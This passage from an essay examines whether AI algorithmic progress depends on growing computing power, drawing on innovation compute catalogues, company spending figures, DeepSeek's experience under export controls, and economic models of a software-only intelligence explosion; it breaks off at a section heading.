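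A strict hardware freeze could impose both kinds of limit at once. If GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 21 of the 36 innovations fit under the first cap, but seven of those used more hardware than eight H100s, which leaves 14. Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36, and the missing figures are mostly for high-compute innovations, since ten of those 13 used more than 10²² FLOP.

However, researchers with few chips can run them for longer. Eight H100s at 30 percent of peak speed could perform 10²³ FLOP in about 16 months, enough for most of the innovations in the catalogue. Counting innovations also gives small improvements the same weight as large ones. The Transformer, which fits easily under both caps, accounted for 72 percent of the doublings in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

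### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett's figures include only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. They leave out unpublished failed attempts, the earlier research each innovation built on, and later tests of whether it still worked in larger models. Those tests can use more computing power than the original work. OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP to develop fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply missing text from the middle of a passage, and DeepSeek later used another 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check it.

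The published figure is therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but Barnett points out that they may have needed less. With less compute, they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

The catalogue also excludes methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep to themselves, and everything that developers do after pre-training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, takes a growing share of compute. Experiments on it may need more or less compute than those in the catalogue.

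### The graphics card of 2011

The LessWrong reader who criticised "time-travel" comparisons draws the opposite lesson from small experiments, arguing that researchers run them because compute is expensive, not because small ones are all they need. If they needed so little, the reader argues, deep learning would have taken off long before graduate students could afford powerful graphics cards. The reader also doubts that progress would merely have been slower if hardware had stopped improving around 2011, when Nvidia's GeForce GTX 590 was new. Researchers with fleets of these cards might never have built a version of AlphaGo that beat every human professional it played, or later GPT-4.

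Part of this can be checked with arithmetic. The GTX 590 cost $699 when it launched in March 2011, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 590*. HGPU group's *nVidia GeForce GTX 590* lists its peak speed as 2,488 billion operations per second. Training runs never reach peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that large pre-training runs on modern chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of peak speed.

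At 30 percent of its peak speed, one GTX 590 performs about 7.5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. It would need about 54 million seconds, or 1.7 years, to perform the Transformer paper's 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A hundred cards, which would have cost about $70,000, would need six days, or 12 days at 15 percent of peak speed.

| Innovation | FLOP in Barnett's catalogue | Time on 100 GTX 590s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens (2015) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 days |
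| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 days |
| Rotary encoding (2021) | 1 × 10²⁰ | 15 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6 × 10²⁰ | 3 months |
| Chinchilla's rule (2022) | 1 × 10²³ | 45 years |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | 4 × 10²³ | 163 years |

The times in the table may be too long. The Transformer's inventors trained the basic version in 12 hours on eight P100s, which have the same peak speed as about 34 GTX 590s. Those 34 cards would take a day and a half for the same job according to the method used for the table.

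In a year, a hundred cards could perform about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-2's training compute. Laboratories could therefore have tested roughly half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue on $70,000 of 2011 gaming hardware, given a year for each innovation and enough memory. Chinchilla's rule would have required far more computing power, but it also helps much less on runs of this size.

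Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, took at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at that minimum, 100,000 GTX 590 graphics cards would have needed more than four years to train it, and the cards alone would have drawn about 36 megawatts. But researchers might still have discovered many of the methods behind it with smaller models.

The history of deep learning also gives only limited support to the reader's view. AlexNet, the 2012 network from which OpenAI measured its 44-fold gain in image recognition, took less than a week to train on two GTX 580 cards, which have the same kind of chip as the GTX 590. Its success persuaded many researchers to take up deep networks. The reader is probably right that affordable graphics cards determined when the field took off, but people could already buy them by 2011.

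### Memory, earlier work and the reasons to try

The table counts operations but not memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 590 3 GB Review* explains that the card's 3 gigabytes are split between two chips, 1.5 gigabytes each. In ordinary 32-bit training, the model's parameters and the optimiser's records take about 16 bytes per parameter. The basic Transformer has 65 million parameters and would need about 1 gigabyte, which leaves little room for the intermediate results of the calculation. The larger version, with 213 million parameters, would need 3.4 gigabytes and wouldn't fit on one chip.

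AlexNet's designers got around the same problem by splitting their network between two cards. Barnett's catalogue also includes ZeRO-Offload, which moves part of the data to the computer's main memory, and methods that discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. All these workarounds need more time or more communication between chips, so the real training runs would have been slower than the table suggests. Researchers limited to 1.5 gigabytes would also have had a stronger reason to invent such methods early.

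Including the earlier work and failed attempts increases the compute needed to develop the Transformer, but doesn't make it impossible. If the true total was ten times the published figure, a hundred cards would take two months. If it was a hundred times, they would take 1.7 years, or a thousand cards would take two months. The comparison with rival systems also depended on compute that other people had used. Sanderson and colleagues give the training compute of one rival, a group of translation networks working together, as 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 30 times as much as all the Transformer paper's experiments. With frozen hardware, the rivals would have been smaller too, so beating them would have taken less compute.

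It is harder to say whether anyone would have tried the idea. The Transformer's inventors wanted a design that used parallel chips better than the LSTM did. The same motive existed in 2011, since the GTX 590 has 1,024 small processors. But the inventors also had good reason to believe in neural translation, because by 2017 neural networks had overtaken the older statistical methods, with help from newer chips and much larger experiments. On 2011 cards that evidence would have come later or been less convincing, and fewer people would have been looking for a better network.

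Researchers could have run the Transformer's experiments on hardware from six years earlier, so the computing requirement alone does not explain why they would have missed it. Whether they would have thought of it by 2017 depends on how much they had learned from earlier, larger experiments, and the catalogue has no figure for that.

### How companies divide their compute

Financial records give some idea of how much computing goes into unpublished experiments. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three AI companies' spending on research and development compute went to final training runs, which produce the models the companies release.

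| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various sizes, synthetic training text, models that the companies never released and other research. The two Chinese companies had to disclose their spending when they went public. OpenAI's total is less certain because it comes from press reports about documents the company showed investors before the year ended. Epoch AI also had to guess the cost of the largest run, GPT-4.5. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, which gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion.

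The other two shares are rough as well. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's disclosed total covers rented computing but not its own machines.

The share of spending also differs from the share of operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while researchers fix the jobs or plan the next run. If OpenAI's experiments got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18 percent of operations, compared with 9.6 percent of spending.

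More recent figures cover larger sums but don't separate experiments from final training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion (66 percent) went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models, up from about 52 percent a year earlier. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter.

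Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development. If the 2024 figures are right, the share for research and development fell from about 74 percent. But OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, so its researchers probably still had more than twice as much compute as before. Epoch AI reports in another analysis that final training runs have been growing more slowly than the supply of compute, which leaves more compute for experiments.

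These proportions show that published experiments are a small part of the total, and that a company on frozen hardware couldn't gain much by cutting its final runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all of its final runs in 2024, it could have spent only about 11 percent more on the rest of its research and development. Taking chips away from customers would have freed far more compute. The proportions don't mean that finding a better method requires ten times the compute of a final run. Companies made these choices while their supply of compute was growing quickly, and much of the spending was for things other than finding better algorithms.

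### DeepSeek under export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese AI research gives a rough idea of what researchers do when good hardware is scarce. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly between chips.

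According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.84 million hours on H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's model or worse. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for such chips, DeepSeek's run would have cost between $4 million and $8 million. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that better algorithms could still raise capabilities if advances in compute suddenly stopped.

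Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even if they are correct, the 11-fold difference includes the effects of choices that Meta could also have made, so it doesn't measure what DeepSeek discovered while chips were scarce. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that Google researchers had shown in 2017 could work in language models, while Meta chose an ordinary Transformer. The two companies also used different training data, and DeepSeek sped up its arithmetic by using less precise numbers for much of it.

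DeepSeek also had much faster hardware than researchers had ten years earlier. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which together have the same peak speed as about 800,000 GTX 590s. DeepSeek's chief executive said that chip bans, not a lack of money, were the company's problem, but the company was short of chips only in comparison with its American rivals.

Barnett lists five methods that DeepSeek developed itself, and each used more compute than the cap, which is GPT-2's training compute. Four used between 9 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP each. Together the five used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of the final run's compute if its chips worked at 30 percent of peak speed. If DeepSeek divided its spending as the three companies in the table did, these published experiments were only 2 to 5 percent of its research and development outside the final run.

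DeepSeek could also draw on large experiments run elsewhere. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett traces in DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from other organisations. One of these is multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several future tokens at once. Meta's researchers used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to develop it, the most of any innovation in the catalogue, and DeepSeek used less than half as much on its own version.

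Followers can also save compute less directly. Denain and Wu describe followers learning from publications and rumours, training on the outputs of leading models, or working out from a model's behaviour how its developers built it. Knowing that something is possible helps them choose which experiments to run. This suggests that followers would spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than leaders do, but the evidence is mixed. MiniMax's share was about twice OpenAI's, while Z.ai's was not much higher than OpenAI's, and all three estimates have wide error ranges.

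A small gap between followers and leaders is therefore weak evidence about what followers could discover alone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. It puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Chinese companies have kept up well despite the controls, but American companies kept running larger experiments during that time, and a worldwide freeze would have stopped both.

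Barnett and Josephson disagree about how much export controls slow the discovery of AI methods. Barnett argues that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they probably have enough chips already. Josephson expects the controls to slow the search for methods that help mainly at large scale, while smaller improvements continue. DeepSeek's record is compatible with both views, because nobody knows what it would have discovered with unlimited access to chips.

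Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disagrees with Josephson that large-scale compute is so important for discovery. He argues that researchers may be able to predict from small experiments how a method will behave in a large model, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world now has fewer of the very largest training runs. Josephson replies that leading companies now run their "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s have the same peak speed as about 40,000 GTX 590s. Experiments of that size may be enough to find most methods without a full training run, but a laboratory with 2011 hardware could not have run them in a reasonable time.

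## Forecasts of AI if computing power grows more slowly

Forecasters who project compute and algorithms as separate trends multiply the two growth rates to get the growth of effective compute. Larger economic models also use effective compute. *GATE* (2025), for example, converts investment in AI into a stock of effective compute, then calculates which work tasks that stock could automate.

### Multiplying two growth rates

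If training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If training compute then stops growing and the two trends are independent, growth in effective compute falls to 3-fold a year.

If efficiency gains partly depend on compute growth, progress slows further. A threefold annual gain in efficiency is about 1.58 doublings a year. If half of those doublings depend on growing compute, 0.79 remain without it, and efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year. If 88 percent do, only 0.19 remain, and efficiency grows about 1.14-fold a year.

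The table compares a complete stop with a milder slowdown, in which compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold. Compute then doubles half as often, which halves the part of efficiency growth that depends on those doublings. At the original rate of 12-fold a year, effective compute would grow 1,000-fold in 2.8 years.

| Share of efficiency growth that depends on compute growth | Annual growth if compute stops | Years to 1,000-fold | Annual growth if compute grows 2-fold | Years to 1,000-fold |
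|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6.3 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Half | 1.7 | 12.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 88% | 1.14 | 52 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

If compute stops growing completely, the forecast ranges from about 6 to 52 years, almost entirely because of different assumptions about the share of algorithmic progress that depends on hardware. In the milder slowdown, it ranges only from 3.9 to 5.3 years. So people who disagree strongly about that share can still make similar forecasts, as long as compute keeps growing at a reasonable rate.

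The shares in the table are assumptions. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88 percent of a past gain to two changes that help more at larger scale, but they did not estimate how much progress would stop if computing power stopped growing. Both changes would still help to some extent at a fixed scale, and researchers could look for other improvements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the same research as showing that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If compute stopped growing and only the small-run rate continued, efficiency would double about 44 percent as often, which is close to the middle row. The small-run rate could overstate progress without compute growth, because researchers found many of the methods with the help of growing compute. It could also understate that progress, because few researchers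 were trying to improve small runs.

### Algorithms with and without a ceiling

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives two models of capability. Both multiply algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T, but the second caps the product at T². Suppose compute stops growing at 1,000 units when A is 100, and A keeps tripling every year. The product would continue to triple every year in the first model, but in the second it would reach the cap of 1,000,000 after a little over two years and stop growing.

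| Years after compute stops | A | Capability in the first model | Capability in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 300 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 8,100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The models give the same results for two years, so normal progress just after compute stops growing would not rule out a ceiling. If compute had kept growing 4-fold a year, A would never have caught up with it, and the models would have given the same results indefinitely.

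If A is already larger than T, however, capability in the second model is T², so a 4-fold increase in compute raises it 16-fold. Someone using the first model would attribute a factor of 4 to compute and the remaining factor of 4 to algorithms, even if nobody had found a better algorithm that year. All of this apparent algorithmic progress would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

The small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the direction of the effect, but none revealed a ceiling. The truth therefore probably lies between the two models, although the appendix says that Gundlach and colleagues have conclusively shown the first to be wrong.

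The appendix also expands on its suggestion that researchers developed large-scale methods because compute was growing. It describes a hypothetical world in which people know exactly which designs would lead to superintelligence but lack the compute to use them well. One reason our world isn't like this is that people without enough compute have little incentive to look for such designs and no way to check that they work. If compute stayed limited, researchers might instead keep finding better ways to use small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

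Shifting research toward methods that need only small training runs would take time, though, and the gains from those methods might also be limited. Academic laboratories are imperfect evidence of how much progress is possible with little compute, because they can use ideas, data and finished models from companies that have far more.

### A forecast of task length

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how many years slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. They forecast the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A system's 50 percent time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every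 seven months.

In the forecast, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to an equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is research compute, and β and λ are positive constants. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E stays fixed, this rate falls as A rises. If E grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.

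This effectively assumes that all long-run algorithmic progress depends on growing research compute. Whitfill and colleagues say they chose this partly for its plausibility and partly to simplify the mathematics. They also exclude any runaway feedback from automated research. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would fade gradually under their equation, so their rule that the two growth rates are proportional works better for a slowdown than for a freeze.

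They estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep rising as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

If computing power grows more slowly, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. If they must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

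To check part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family used nearly the same methods, so the differences between them mostly reflected compute. A tenfold increase in training compute made the time horizon roughly 2.8 times longer. The relationship was fairly regular over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for this flattening increased the forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

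These comparisons test the link between training compute and capability, but algorithms hardly change within a model family, so the comparisons don't test the more important assumption that research compute drives algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which both researchers and compute contribute to algorithmic progress. They gave labour two-thirds of the weight and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would slow it by about 90 percent, lengthening a doubling time of seven months to nearly six years. Adding labour changes the result little because compute was growing much faster than the staff, and because training compute still has its own direct effect.

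Their model also implies that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3-fold growth in the illustration, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses METR's data with different statistical models and questions what the time horizon measures and how useful it is. Forecasts several years beyond the data could therefore be wrong even if the link to compute is right.

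### Current growth in computing power

Compute growth has slowed by some measures but not by others. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. But that rate is fitted to the whole period, so it could hide a recent slowdown. In a 2025 podcast by Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman, Edelman thought growth had probably fallen below 5-fold a year.

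Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A company that waits can train with better chips and better methods, and a long run delays the work of turning the model into a product. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent range of 2025 to 2029.

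Dividing 5 by 1.4 leaves growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Edelman's estimate was lower, at 2.5-fold to 3-fold. The two researchers nevertheless expected a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP five years after that run would require growth of about 2.9-fold a year.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from spending. Epoch AI reports that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips have delivered 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. The figures cover different periods, but multiplying them gives compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year, with spending accounting for roughly three-quarters of the doublings. If chips kept improving at this rate but spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only about 1.5-fold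 a year.

Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If new supply keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total stock will eventually slow toward that rate.

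Other figures show little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. It also reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the growth rate will have fallen to roughly 2-fold a year.

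Leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI's compute grew 4-fold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI would need the entire supply within four or five years. If the leading developers together had used half and all grew 4-fold a year, they would need the entire supply in about 18 months.

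Construction times may also slow growth in computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. A company can rent chips almost immediately, but a data centre usually takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Investors prefer to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next, so longer projects also delay their decisions. By Epoch AI's estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

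Epoch AI concedes that the effect could be about half as large. The first Colossus data centre took only 122 days to build, and governments could choose to speed up projects. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Predictions of an imminent slowdown have been wrong before. Some years ago CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that one might already have begun because of the cost of training, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. Companies have since kept building much larger systems, though cost has become a more serious limit.

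Slower growth in chip supply has not yet brought slower progress in capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. The faster rise coincided with slower growth in new chip capacity, which fits poorly with a simple rule that the two growth rates move together. But a new method can speed up progress temporarily, and companies could put a larger share of their compute into training models to reason.

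### The cost of a fixed capability

The cost of matching an older AI system may keep falling even if the frontier advances more slowly. Companies build new frontier systems with better algorithms and more compute, but better algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, so total compute doesn't have to grow for that cost to fall.

Suppose compute stops growing, chip prices stay fixed, and efficiency keeps improving at one of the rates in the first table. After ten years, the training cost of a fixed capability would be about 59,000 times lower at 3-fold a year, 240 times lower at 1.7-fold, and less than 4 times lower at 1.14-fold. If chip performance per dollar kept rising 49 percent a year, the annual cost reduction in the middle case would increase from 1.7-fold to about 2.6-fold.

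These savings could be overestimated, because some methods become less useful as the training run shrinks. In the appendix's second model, the compute needed to reach a given capability even has a floor. Reaching a capability of 100,000 takes 1,000 units of compute when A is 100. As A rises to about 316, the compute needed falls to 316 units. Further improvements in A can't reduce it, because A is then as large as T, so the total saving is only about 3-fold.

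The cost of running a finished model has often fallen much faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The fastest of these declines may not last. Much of the drop in price comes from small models that match older, larger ones, but cheaper chips and competition between sellers also contribute.

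Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The gain may come from chips better suited to the work as well as from better software.

During a compute slowdown, companies with less money could match systems that only the leaders could once afford. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, the slowdown delays the first system with a one-month time horizon by four years, but a system with a shorter horizon could still become much cheaper in the meantime. The gap between leaders and followers would then narrow, unless the savings depended on distilling larger models that the leaders refused to share or could no longer afford to train.

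## AI systems doing AI research on a fixed stock of chips

If AI systems learn to do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory could add research labour far faster than it could buy chips. Its computing power would be almost fixed, as in a hardware freeze, but it might have thousands of times as many researchers. Whether progress would then accelerate depends largely on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

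### The argument for rapid software-only progress

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents evidence that automated research could speed up AI progress enough to overcome diminishing returns. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems become able to do the work of human researchers, from proposing ideas to running and interpreting experiments.
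2. With many more researchers of this kind, research output rises a great deal even though the stock of chips stays fixed.
3. The better algorithms they find let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
4. New improvements don't become harder to find so quickly that they cancel out the extra research effort.

If all four are true, each round of improvements makes the next one arrive sooner.

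The frozen-hardware question bears mainly on the second premise. If researchers needed each new generation of machines to find better algorithms, a thousand times as many researchers might achieve little on today's machines. The question also bears on the third premise, because many improvements help less when training runs can't grow. We can't learn from the history of algorithms whether AI systems will be able to replace researchers.

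### How far labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research output, F, is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects the importance of compute. Economists call the general formula a constant-elasticity production function because σ doesn't change with how much of each input a laboratory uses. At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

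Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, and we measure K, L and F relative to their starting values, so each begins at 1. The table shows research output as labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
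| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

When the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research output, however many researchers there are. At 0.5 the ceiling is twice the original output, so 1,000 times the labour has almost the same effect as a million times. But the ceiling rises quickly as the elasticity approaches 1. At 0.8 it is 16 times the original output, enough to fit a year of research into about three weeks. An elasticity below 1 therefore still allows a large temporary speedup.

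### When progress would keep accelerating

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this formula with the equation for algorithmic progress used in the forecast of task length. Research output replaces research compute in that equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × F^λ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Whitfill and Wu assume that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher and that the number of copies a laboratory can run is proportional to A, so doubling A doubles the AI workforce.

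If σ is above 1, research output eventually grows in proportion to the workforce, and so to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it keeps rising if λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort.

If σ is 1, research output grows more slowly than the workforce, as A^(1−γ). With equal weights for labour and compute, the returns must then exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research output levels off and growth slows, unless β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as they accumulate. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

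### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from how companies had responded to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company has a reason to use more compute per researcher, and it will add more if compute can easily replace researchers. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should rise 4-fold at an elasticity of 2 but only 1.4-fold at 0.5.

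One study used 27 observations of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies greatly increased their compute per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, well above 1.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and those models have grown. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it allowed, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra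 experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how the same records can produce such different estimates. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity is 2, because 100 is 10². Suppose also that the company's largest model has grown 1,000-fold. Each near-frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. Measured by near-frontier experiments instead of total compute, the elasticity is 0.5, because 10 is the square root of 100.

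Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version, which uses raw compute as the input. But if raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of the training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it changed it drastically.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also conflicts with Josh You's estimate for Epoch AI that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs. In the second version, training compute appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation seems to account for 98 percent of the variation.

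The first result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating chip prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just below 1. The second result stays near or below zero in all their checks.

Even perfect records from those years would leave a large gap in the evidence, because staff and compute both grew throughout. The argument for software-only progress concerns a company with 1,000 times the labour and no extra compute, and the elasticity might be much lower in that extreme case than in ordinary years.

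### Returns to research effort

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated the returns to research effort in several kinds of software. The returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, when effort grows at a steady percentage rate. If the returns are 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists a later estimate for language models.

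| Field | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so even if labour could fully replace compute, the data can't show whether progress would speed up or fade. The chess estimate is the most precise, with a central value of 0.83. It comes from the Stockfish program between 2013 and 2024, when volunteers supplied more and more processor time for its tests.

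All the estimates come from periods when hardware was improving, and Erdil and colleagues warn that growth in experimental compute may have caused some of the progress that their method attributes to researchers. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year while the number of researchers grows 2.3-fold. If researchers were the only input, the returns to research would be about 1.3, enough for progress to accelerate. But suppose research compute also grew 4-fold a year and mattered as much as labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. The combined input then grew about 3-fold a year, so the returns to both inputs together would be about 1. On a fixed stock of chips, only labour could grow, and the returns to labour alone would be about 0.5, half the level needed for acceleration.

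More years of data might not solve the problem, because it is hard to separate the effects of two quantities that both grow at steady rates. Erdil and colleagues found this in US productivity data from 1948 to 2014, when the number of researchers and the level of technology rose almost in step. For estimating the effect of each on later progress, the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations. Staff and compute at AI companies have also risen together, and over a much shorter period.

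SAT solvers have the highest estimated returns, but Fichte and colleagues found that much of the benefit of new solvers depended on new hardware. Researchers confined to the old machines could have worked just as hard and gained less. They might also have found tricks for slow machines that nobody looked for, so the historical estimates could overstate or understate the returns on fixed hardware. Leaving compute out of the estimates still seems the larger problem for AI, where research compute has grown so quickly.

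### Hanson's inference and the replies

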